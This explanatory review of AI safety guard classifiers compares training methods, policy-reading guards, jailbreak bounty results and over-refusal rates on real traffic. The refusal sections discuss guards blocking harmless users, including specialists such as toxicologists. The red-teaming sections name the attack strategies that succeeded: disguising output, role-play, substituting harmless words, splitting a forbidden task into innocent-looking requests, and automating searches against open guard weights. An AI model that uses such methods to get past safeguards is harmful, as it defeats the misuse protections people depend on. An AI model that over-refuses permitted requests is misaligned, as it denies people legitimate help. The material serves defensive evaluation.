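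Some evidence suggests that guards stop responses too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the harmful tokens in 300 responses from several benchmarks. Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop the responses well before the first marked token. The researchers attribute this to training on token labels, which they say teaches guards to react to isolated keywords. But they were promoting a rival method that needs no such labels, and another possible cause is that a guard that can see the prompt may have reached a verdict before the response begins.

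### A guard that judged the prompt

HaloGuard 2.0, released by Astroware AI in 2026, gave its developers a way to test for this. It is a small exchange guard with 0.8 billion weights, and it uses the same constitution as the company's earlier input guard. For each harmful response in its training data, Lenin and colleagues recorded an onset, the first character of the passage that makes the response harmful. If a response begins with a refusal and then gives the procedure anyway, the onset is where the procedure starts. They labeled each token 0 before the onset and 1 from the onset on.

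When a response turned from safe to harmful, training gave the 16 tokens on either side of that point five times the normal weight in the loss, so that the guard would learn when to intervene. The guard stops a response if two consecutive tokens score at least 0.70, or if a single token scores at least 0.975, which lets it catch very short harmful answers.

The labels were of little use in the first version, because only 2.2% of the 144,721 harmful responses had any safe text before the harm. The models that wrote them tended to start answering immediately. The guard could do well by predicting from the prompt whether the response would be harmful, so training did little to teach it to detect where a response became harmful.

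Lenin and colleagues built 332 matched pairs of responses to check what the guard had learned. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays safe. A guard handles a pair correctly if it flags only the harmful response.

| Responses flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
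| Only the safe one | 0% |

In 86% of pairs the guard treated both responses alike, and it never got a pair the wrong way round (last row). Lenin and colleagues argue that a guard that was reading the responses badly would sometimes have done so. This suggests that the guard was basing its decisions on the prompt, which both responses shared. On the harmful responses, it typically fired 40 tokens before the harm began.

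The same pattern appeared on the benchmarks. In a later, intermediate version, 37% of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response, before it had any real content. Ordinary F1 scores don't reveal this, because they measure only whether the guard flagged a response at some point.

### Twin responses and averaged weights

To correct the guard, the developers collected its mistakes and generated 106,043 new responses that targeted them. They used paired counterfactuals again, but this time kept the prompt fixed and varied the response. About half of the new harmful responses begin with safe text. The generator wrote the safe and harmful parts separately, so the point where the harmful text begins is known exactly. In the first phase, a language model had to find that point by quoting the first harmful passage.

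Two failed attempts show why it matters how the pairs are built. In the first, the developers relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding harmful twins. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. In the second, different generators wrote the safe and harmful twins. The share of matched pairs that the guard handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its F1 on the benchmarks barely changed. The developers suspect that the guard had partly learned to distinguish the generators' writing styles, and they afterwards used the same generator for both twins.

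They then trained a copy of the first guard on the new responses. In an early round, this corrected guard did worse than the original on six English benchmarks, with a macro F1 (the plain average of the six F1 scores) of 69.1 against 72.8. It relied less on the prompt, but its scores had bunched together, so no single threshold separated harmful from harmless responses as well as before. Training a new guard on the old and new data together gave a macro F1 of 70.7.

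What worked was to average the two guards, weight by weight:

θ_released = ½ θ_original + ½ θ_corrected

This is possible because the corrected guard started as a copy of the original, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The released guard scores a macro F1 of 83.6, with 38% fewer false positives than the original. The best version of Qwen3Guard-Stream has five times as many weights and scores 81.0 on the same benchmarks.

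Some of this gain may not carry over to other data. The developers chose the guard's thresholds on the same six benchmarks they used to test it, though macro F1 was still 83.3 when they chose the thresholds on one half and tested on the other. They also based the new training data partly on mistakes from those benchmarks. They kept the benchmark responses out of training, but the guard was still trained on similar cases, and splitting the benchmarks in half doesn't correct for that. The improvement was also uneven. On WildGuardTest, a benchmark with many adversarial prompts, the false-positive rate fell from 14.1% to 4.9%, but the guard still missed 30% of the harmful responses, slightly more than before.

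Averaging also brought back part of the original fault. In an earlier round of training, the equal average detected 47.6% of harm that began partway through a response, compared with 72.6% for the corrected guard alone. But the average had a higher macro F1, at 81.0 compared with 76.3. A developer who cares most about stopping harm early might give the corrected guard more than half the weight. Even then, the guard can flag a response only after some harmful text has been written, so Lenin and colleagues advise anyone who can't tolerate a leak on the most dangerous topics to hold back a short stretch of each response before displaying it.

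## Can a guard read the policy when it runs instead of being trained on it?

HaloGuard, Qwen3Guard and Anthropic's guards have their policy trained into their weights, so a developer who changes a rule has to train the guard again. A policy-reading guard, such as Llama Guard, takes the policy as part of its prompt, along with the content to be judged. The developer only has to edit the prompt to change a rule, and can use a different policy for each request.

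Newer guards of this type accept whole policies rather than a list of categories, and those policies can include rules that have little to do with safety. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a policy for finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and one for finding fake reviews on a shopping site.

Putting the rules in the prompt doesn't by itself make a guard follow them. Anthropic's input guard also has a description of harmful content in its prompt, but that description stayed the same throughout training, so the guard didn't need to learn how to respond to changes in it.

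### Training a guard to follow the text

A language model can already judge to some extent what is offensive or dangerous, and its judgments match the policy on most content. A guard can therefore do well in training without using the policy. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut by training a guard on policies that contradict each other. The guard, also called CoPE, has 9 billion weights and comes from the company Zentropi. In its training data, a post that insults an ethnic group might violate a strict hate-speech policy but comply with one that forbids only threats. If half the policies forbid the post and half permit it, a guard that doesn't use the policy is right about that post at most half the time.

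The team covered seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each, they wrote a moderate policy and four versions that ranged from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also made three to five small edits to each version, such as removing one group from the list of protected groups. This produced 15 to 25 policies for each of those subjects, all applied to the same posts.

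Having a guard read the policy when it runs only works if the policy clearly settles each case. To find vague wording, the team had a language model paraphrase each policy, then used a tool based on GPT-4 to label posts under both versions. People reviewed the posts that got different labels, and the team revised the policy until the F1 between the two sets of labels was above 0.9. Anyone writing a policy for a guard could use the same check.

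CoPE answers with a single token, 0 or 1, and does not reason first. Chakrabarti and colleagues tested it on posts and policies held out of training, and gave the same policies to GPT-4o, a much larger general model. On hate speech, CoPE's F1 was 91% and GPT-4o's was 87%. The two tied at 88% on self-harm. On harassment, CoPE scored 73% and GPT-4o scored 30%, because GPT-4o caught 17% of the violations. But the held-out policies were further versions of policies on the seven subjects CoPE had trained on, in the same format. On Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset whose policy the team had not written, both models scored 84%.

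Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, reduce the policy to a yes-or-no question about a text or an image. Shieldstral has 3 billion weights, and the team trained it on about 54 million examples. Many of these pair one text with several questions, some of which have the answer "yes" and some "no". A guard that only detects harm in general will get such examples wrong. For instance, a text about a kidnapping is harmful, but if the question is whether it describes deliberate physical harm, the right answer may be no. Shieldstral doesn't reason before answering either. Its score compares the model's raw scores, z, for the two possible answers:

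s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

The team tested Shieldstral on a new set of categories, with names and boundaries different from those in training and one question for each category. It reached an F1 of 91.3%. On a similar validation set, a version trained only on public safety datasets scored 61.1%, and adding 4.4 million generated examples that contrast neighbouring categories raised this to 84.4%. Both validation scores are less impressive given that most of the correct answers in that set were "yes". Before training, the model answered "no" to everything and was right 37.8% of the time, so a guard that always answered "yes" would have had an F1 of about 77%.

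Short questions also lack the definitions and exceptions that real policies have, so a high score on 90 such questions is weak evidence that Shieldstral could apply a full page of rules.

### Reasoning about the rules first

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download, with about 20 billion and 120 billion weights. They write out their reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict, and developers can set how much effort the models put into this reasoning. They follow the approach of Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts.

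OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which the models received several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The smaller model got 43.6% of cases right and the larger one 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much stronger general model. The two gpt-oss models that OpenAI started from scored about 32%.

The scoring rule makes these figures look worse than they are. A guard that was right 85% of the time on each of five policies would be right on all five only 44% of the time, if its errors were independent. OpenAI did not report how many policies it used or whether the models' training had included them. Calvi and colleagues' test gives better evidence on unfamiliar policies because another company designed it. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 94.1% on that test, the highest of any model and 2.8 points above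 Shieldstral.

Calvi and colleagues think reasoning helped by breaking an unfamiliar policy into familiar parts. But gpt-oss-safeguard is also nearly seven times as large as Shieldstral, which could explain the gap. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison because users can switch reasoning on or off in the same guard. Nvidia's guard has 4 billion weights and reads text and images. To teach it to follow new policies, the team trained it on policies paired with verdicts, drawn from fields such as healthcare, finance and education. Many of the policies cover which topics a chatbot may discuss. The team taught it to reason using explanations that a much larger model wrote and another model shortened.

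The table gives its F1 under policies supplied in the prompt, next to that of Granite Guardian 3.3, IBM's policy-reading guard. The first four rows come from a benchmark published with DynaGuard, another guard for user-defined policies. The rest come from CoSA, a benchmark of rules for particular settings.

| Policy | Nemotron, no reasoning | Nemotron, reasoning | Granite Guardian 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
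| Safety | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Finance | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Tax | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Prompt injection | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Game | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Public prosecutor | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Book publisher | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Language learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Nemotron averages 0.85 with or without reasoning. Reasoning raises its score by 11 points on the game policy but lowers it by 13 on the film policy, so a developer should try both settings on their own rules. Singh and colleagues recommend reasoning mainly for audits, where someone needs to see why the guard made a decision.

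OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may include made-up content that doesn't reflect the policy in its prompt. A policy writer can use the reasoning to help find a confusing rule, but it doesn't prove that the guard applied the rule correctly.

Reading the policy from the prompt also creates a security problem, because the content to check sits in the same prompt and a user can make it look like a new instruction. OpenAI tested whether a user message could make a model output a phrase that the developer's instructions forbade. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model withheld the phrase 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was trained from. The test used it as a chatbot, so this is only indirect evidence of how it would behave as a guard.

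### Prompting a general model

A developer could also skip the special training and give the policy to a strong general model. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues compared this approach with their own fine-tuned guards, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. They prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as the input and output guards in three ways: with instructions alone, with instructions to reason first, and with 32 labelled examples.

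The fine-tuned guards blocked the most jailbreaks, caused the smallest rise in refusals on real traffic (0.38 percentage points) and added the least to running costs (23.7%).

The cost gap comes mostly from the size of the model. In a sample of real traffic, the average exchange had 19,323 tokens of input and 607 of output, and a guard has to read nearly all of them whichever method the developer uses. At Anthropic's prices at the time, $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, prompted Sonnet guards would add about 89% to the cost of an exchange. Reasoning would raise that to about 100%, because the two guards together wrote an average of 483 reasoning tokens. These figures assume that reusing the fixed instructions costs nothing, so they understate the cost of the version with 32 examples.

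Prompted guards generally became more robust as their prompts included more examples that they had got wrong with instructions alone. But each example lengthens the prompt, and even with 32 examples the larger model did not match the fine-tuned Haiku.

This comparison was not entirely fair to prompting. The input guard's instructions described chemical-weapons information in general terms and warned about disguises, but left out the constitution's long list of harmless categories. The fine-tuned guard had the same instructions and also learned from examples of every category. The result shows that training added a lot to those instructions, but not how well Sonnet would have done with the whole constitution in its prompt.

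Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also an old model, released in 2024. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested the newer GPT-5.2 at the bank JPMorgan, comparing it in two financial applications with a guard of only one billion weights. The guard was trained on just 1,000 examples, a mix of real harmless queries and synthetic harmful ones. It detected prompt injections, which are attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, with a macro F1 (the average of the scores for safe and unsafe queries) of 0.92, against 0.73 for GPT-5.2.

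On off-topic questions, the small trained guard had a macro F1 of 0.66 and GPT-5.2 had 0.45, but neither did well. Since 154 of the 200 test questions were on topic, a guard that flagged nothing would have had a macro F1 of 0.44 and an accuracy of 77%, slightly above the trained guard's 76%. Lakara and colleagues had another language model write GPT-5.2's prompts so that skilful wording wouldn't favour either side. A developer would probably revise the prompt after seeing its mistakes, so the test may understate what prompting can do.

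OpenAI promotes gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard that reads the policy when it runs, but reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. OpenAI recommends those classifiers for more complex risks.

On common harms, though, the gap between fixed-policy guards and guards trained to read policies is small. Lenin and colleagues collected results for detecting harmful responses on six benchmarks. Shieldstral averages an F1 of 82.5, gpt-oss-safeguard 80.9 and Nemotron 80.2, while the best fixed-policy guards, HaloGuard 2.0 and Qwen3Guard, score 83.6. On detecting harmful prompts, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard beat Qwen3Guard but trail the first HaloGuard. All these comparisons come from companies promoting their own guards. The benchmarks also barely test custom policies, so they show only that a guard can gain flexibility without losing much accuracy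 on ordinary harms.

### One policy change, two kinds of guard

Suppose a chatbot's policy forbids all advice on picking locks. The company now wants to allow it for hobbyists and people locked out of their own homes, but still forbid help with burglary.

| Step | Policy-reading guard | Fixed-policy guard |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rule | Edit the policy in the prompt | Edit the constitution |
| Prepare examples | Add a few near the new boundary to the prompt | Relabel old examples and generate thousands of new ones |
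| Train | Nothing to do | Retrain or fine-tune the guard |
| Test | Compare old and new policies on labelled cases | Compare old and new guards, and reset the threshold |
| Release | Replace the text | Replace the weights |

For the policy-reading guard, most of the work is wording the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends including instructions, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and short examples near the boundary. It advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens. The company might define a burglary request as one that mentions someone else's property or avoiding detection. It should also test requests that have nothing to do with locks, in case the edit affected them. Staff would be able to finish in hours if they already had a set of test cases, and they could undo the change in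 minutes.

With a fixed-policy guard, the company has to find every old example whose label is now wrong, including translations and disguised versions. Relabelling them all as harmless could make the guard miss real harm, as happened with HaloGuard 2.0, so the company would also need to add new burglary requests alongside the permitted ones.

Training a guard can be cheap. Lenin and colleagues trained the first version of HaloGuard 2.0 on 478,532 responses in 4.6 hours on two H100 chips, then took 62 minutes to correct it with another 106,043. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, those runs cost about $28 and $6. Larger guards cost more to train, but for a small one most of the expense is in making and checking the examples.

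After the change, the fixed-policy guard needs no more compute per request than before, while the policy-reading guard needs extra. It has to take the rules into account on every request, although it can store its processing of the policy and reuse it. Reasoning is harder to reuse because it differs each time. If the chatbot handles a million exchanges a day and the guards write as much reasoning as Anthropic's prompted ones did, they produce 483 million extra tokens daily. CoPE and Shieldstral avoid this by answering with one token.

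### Choosing between them

A fixed-policy guard suits a narrow policy that rarely changes, such as Anthropic's chemical-weapons policy, especially when traffic is heavy and attackers have strong reasons to get through. A large training set is worth building because it will stay useful, and the developer can add new jailbreaks to it as attackers find them. A fixed-policy guard is also better for stopping a response partway through. Lenin and colleagues point out that gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron and Shieldstral all judge completed responses.

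A policy-reading guard is the better choice when the rules are new or still changing, or when the developer has too few examples to train on. It also suits a company whose products need different rules, since one set of weights can serve both a children's tutor and a site for crime writers. Developers can also adapt existing policies, such as those OpenAI has published for protecting teenagers, which cover subjects like dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. Where accuracy matters, each policy should have its own prompt, because OpenAI found that gpt-oss-safeguard became somewhat less accurate with each policy added to the prompt.

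A general model with no special training is quick to set up and useful for trying out a policy, but in these tests much smaller trained guards usually matched or beat it.

Large developers can combine the methods. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content on the subject, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. When it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns about the real risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all the computing power used. Once the policy stops changing, a developer could use the policy-reading guard to label a large set of examples and train a fixed-policy guard on them, which would take less computing power to run. People would still need to check the difficult cases, or the new guard would learn the old one's mistakes.

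## Do these guards stop determined attackers?

Determined attackers respond to each refusal by changing the prompt and trying again, so a fixed set of test prompts can't show how well a guard stops them. Human red teaming, where a developer pays people to attack the system for days or weeks, gives better evidence. Anthropic has published detailed counts from several such tests of its own guards.

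### The first bounty

Sharma and colleagues ran the first one through HackerOne, a company that manages rewards for people who report security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the guards blocked them at least three times. The group included university professors, professional red teamers and newcomers. The team described the system's design to participants and gave them ten forbidden questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. The reward was up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions a single strategy could get answered.

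To measure how detailed an answer was, the team had a helpful-only model answer each question and turned its answers into a checklist of the key facts. A language model then scored participants' answers against the checklist. An answer counted if it scored at least half the average for the helpful-only model's answers.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at that level, so the team concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six. When the team required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, the best report contained answers to five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports.

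The team estimates that participants spent 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with self-reported hours, so it may be too high. Even if it is accurate, a universal jailbreak could still exist. If people found such jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of effort, finding none in 4,720 hours would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one per 1,600 hours, which is a month of full-time work for ten people.

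Some features of the test favoured the guards. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no company could accept in a product. Participants were also paid once an answer reached half the detail, so they had little reason to push further. The total depended heavily on the choice of questions, since only four reports had answers to the hardest question and more than 30 had answers to the easiest.

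Other features of the programme favoured the attackers. For most of it, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, while someone trying to make a weapon gets no such feedback. Many of the best reports also seemed to succeed more by exploiting the grading rubric than by getting past the guards. Participants reworded a question until it looked innocent, or got very long answers that happened to mention enough of the rubric's items.

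Sharma and colleagues used the best participant's score in a rough model of a long weapons project. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. If partial information were useless, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But the model treats the steps as independent and equally hard, and a real attacker could find some of the missing steps elsewhere.

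The team also ran a random sample of the participants' prompts through different versions of the system to see which parts were doing the work:

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Model with alignment training | about 14% |
| The same model with an input guard | 2% |
| The same model with input and output guards | 0.5% |

Alignment training made little difference against these prompts, but the guards made a large one. The helpful-only model's rate is low, probably because participants had changed many of the questions so much that even this model gave no harmful answer.

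### A later system and a public challenge

The prototype refused too much and cost too much to run, so Sharma and colleagues built the cheaper chemical-weapons guards based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They tested these guards automatically with prompts that combined known jailbreaks, new ones from Anthropic's red teamers, and changes to the text such as translation. They kept only prompts that worked on a helpful-only model. To check that the guards had learned more than the tricks in their training data, they also set aside 5,681 attempts that used other techniques. On held-out attempts, the guards cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%.

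That 4.4% rate is per attempt, and an attacker can make many. Someone who made 50 independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a guard that blocks a technique once will usually block it again. Each success also answers only one question, and Sharma and colleagues found that no single technique in the test answered all ten. But the techniques were fixed in advance, and the team had tuned the guards' thresholds on the same collection of jailbreaks, which may have improved the result a little.

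In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week, which gave attackers time to adapt, and invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two.

Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the participant had to feed in parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some of the other questions. The other two got answers to all eight questions, but not with a single strategy that met the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The most successful strategies included disguising the output, role-play, and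 replacing incriminating words with harmless ones.

The challenge showed that a member of the public could find a universal jailbreak within a week. It doesn't show that this system was weaker than the prototype, because finding one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is statistically compatible with finding none in 4,720.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week. In normal service, it could investigate accounts that keep setting off the guards and retrain the guards against a new technique. However, once someone has spent hours finding a universal jailbreak and published it, other people can use it with almost no effort until the developer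 responds.

### Four systems compared

By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had run similar bounties on four successive systems, with eight questions and top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever an attack drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. To compare campaigns of different sizes, they calculated the number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts. The rates were 0.0187, 0.0089, 0.0088 and 0.0051 respectively, which looks like steady progress.

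But the rates are based on very few findings. The table restates them per million attempts, with 95% intervals calculated by assuming that findings follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events that occur independently at a constant rate.

| System | Main model | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
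| Exchange guard | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Cascade of two exchange guards | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Cascade starting with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The last row shows how little a single finding can establish. If the expected number of findings is λ, the probability of seeing one or none is:

P(0 or 1) = e^(−λ) · (1 + λ)

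The probability of at most one finding falls to 2.5% only when the expected number, λ, reaches 5.57, or 28 per million attempts. The true rate could therefore be as high as that, and the campaign could still have produced only one finding by chance. That upper limit is higher than the rate observed for the oldest system.

All four intervals overlap, and direct comparisons are no more conclusive. If a later system were really no better than the first, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to it 25% of the time for the exchange guard, 11% for the two-guard cascade and 15% for the cascade with a probe. The counts don't establish that any later system is better than the first, and they are too weak to rank the three later systems against one another.

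Combining the three later systems, which all read the response with its prompt, gives somewhat stronger evidence. Attackers found 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts on them, or 8.1 per million, compared with 18.7 per million for the older design. Chance would produce a gap that large in the later systems' favour about 4% of the time, and in either direction about 7% of the time. So exchange guards are probably harder to beat, but these counts alone don't prove it.

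The intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty, because one person who finds a weakness may report several attacks based on it, and the findings may therefore not be independent. The campaigns also differed. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants sample questions with their rubrics, and shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. These changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the newer systems' lower rates more impressive. But the team also stopped deducting credits for each attempt. If people then sent more casual queries, the rate per attempt would fall without any improvement in the guards.

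The counts support the conclusion that serious weaknesses are rare in all four systems. Even the highest upper limit, 32 per million, is about one per 31,000 attempts.

### Universal jailbreaks after the first bounty

An attack can count as a high-risk vulnerability even if it leaves up to two of the eight questions unanswered. Against the oldest system, four attacks got answers to all eight, with half the detail an unguarded model gives. They took an average of 27 hours' work, by the participants' own estimates. (Anthropic's public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions only one universal jailbreak for the first generation.) One attack got the same result against the exchange guard and took 100 hours.

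For the two-guard cascade, Cunningham and colleagues report that no attack in the bounty answered every question in as much detail as an unguarded model. An attack may still have answered them all in half that detail, the standard they used for the other systems. In a footnote, they add that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Bounty participants had made 569,000 attempts on it, so even a large bounty can give a poor idea of what a well-equipped specialist could do.

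The final system, the cascade with a probe, has the best record. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody got all eight questions answered even at half the detail. By the same reasoning as for the first bounty, this rules out only rates above about one universal jailbreak per 580 hours, so it is weaker evidence than the first bounty's result. Cunningham and colleagues note that the single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, longer than the first one took in any other system. But a campaign with 13 findings will usually have an early one, even if the system it tests is no weaker.

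Disguising a request to get past a guard can also make the main model's answers worse, because the disguise interferes with its reasoning. Cunningham and colleagues applied two successful attacks to GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Someone following a chemical procedure obtained with the second attack would get many steps wrong and might not know which. Because the two attacks differed so much, the researchers worry that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

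### Guards that anyone can download

Evidence for open guards such as HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard comes mainly from fixed benchmarks, so it doesn't show how well they would stop attackers who adapt. Even fixed benchmarks can be hard for them, as HaloGuard 2.0's misses on WildGuardTest show.

Publishing the weights also gives attackers an advantage that Anthropic's bounty participants didn't have. Attackers can run the guard on their own computers, see its exact score for each version of a prompt, and automate the search for a version that passes. The developer can't see these attempts or suspend accounts over them. Only the finished attack reaches the real system, where the main model may still refuse. Fine-tuning an open guard on private examples probably makes this practice less useful, but attacks on one version of a guard may still work on another.

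### Deployed guards in late 2026

Outsiders can also find weaknesses after a model's release, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in one case, the researchers' technique also got the model to write code that exploited a vulnerability. Anthropic trained its new guard against that technique, so the guard's high success rate there doesn't show how well it would work against a different one. The company says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic also opened a standing programme on HackerOne for people who find ways to get hacking help from Fable 5.

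After the incident, Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Severity on this scale depends on how much the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that model or for Fable 5, but says that Anthropic does not expect its guards to be perfectly robust.

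Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards with an automated attacker, a helpful-only model that simulates a human red teamer. The attacker can make 400 calls to the guarded model, is shown when the guards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. A program checks whether the attacker has achieved a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files in a sealed test environment. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 had.

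Three outside organisations also tested the cybersecurity safeguards:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that could be weaponised |
| Gray Swan | An automated attacker on 24 pieces of vulnerable code and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones |

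These results are encouraging, but the tests were small. Finding no universal jailbreak in 74 hours rules out only discovery rates above about one per 25 hours. In Anthropic's earlier bounties, attackers who found high-risk vulnerabilities often needed about 30 hours each, and most participants found none.

Trajectory Labs found a limit that better classification would not remove. In ten sessions, its testers split a forbidden task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never told Fable 5.1 the overall aim. Anthropic's policy allows such requests, so the guards correctly let them through. Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1, in which case the testers gained little from its help. If that expectation is wrong,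 stopping this kind of attack would require a guard that connects requests across separate conversations, or a policy that forbids work defenders rely on.

Anthropic hires some of its outside testers and chooses which models to submit to governments. The UK AI Security Institute had tested earlier versions of Anthropic's guards. But according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company released Mythos 5.1, the version of the same model with looser safeguards, without submitting it to the institute. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

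On November 9, Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, to all users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) attributes this wide access to the model's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Three weeks later, Amodei explained why the company had paused the release of new frontier models. He wrote that Anthropic's classifiers for blocking misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

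A guard that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for a more capable one. If the guard lets through one serious attack in 100,000 attempts, the harm depends on what the main model can do for the person who gets through. A more capable model might also give usable answers when an attack is disguised in a way that would have ruined an older model's reasoning. The guard therefore has to improve to keep the risk constant.

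## What do guards block by mistake?

Lowering a guard's threshold is the easiest way to make it stop more attacks, but it also blocks more people who meant no harm. Anthropic has published refusal rates on real traffic for several of its systems. These rates have fallen a lot, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| System | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Refused traffic | about 44% |
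| Improved guards, same constitution | False positives on traffic | about 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons guards, 2025 | Increase in refused conversations | 0.38 points |
| Separate input and output guards, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | Refused traffic | 0.073% |
| Exchange guard | Refused traffic | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange guards | Refused traffic | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | Refused queries, December 2025 | 0.050% |

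The fairest measure of progress in 2025 is the drop from 44% to 1.74%, because Sharma and colleagues kept the same constitution. The better-known 0.38-point increase comes from guards that cover only chemical weapons, so part of the improvement is due to forbidding less. It also represents only about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 points.

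Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05%, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the older design. They compare the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement. The final system refused slightly more than the two systems in between, and its clearest advantage over them was that it needed less compute to run.

Part of the gap between 0.38% and 0.073% probably comes from the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues accepted up to 5% false positives on WildChat's single-turn queries, while Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their guards to flag 0.1% of WildChat. The unit may matter too, since Sharma's team counted conversations and Cunningham's team counted queries, at least for the final system. If a guard has an independent 0.073% chance of refusing each query, it will interrupt 0.36% of five-query conversations.

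### Who gets blocked

An overall refusal rate is an average over groups of users, weighted by how much traffic each group sends:

overall rate = Σ (group's share of traffic × group's refusal rate)

If toxicologists sent 0.1% of all queries and a guard mistakenly refused half of them, those refusals would add only 0.05 percentage points to the overall rate of mistaken refusals. A company could therefore report a very low rate even if its product was of little use to toxicologists.

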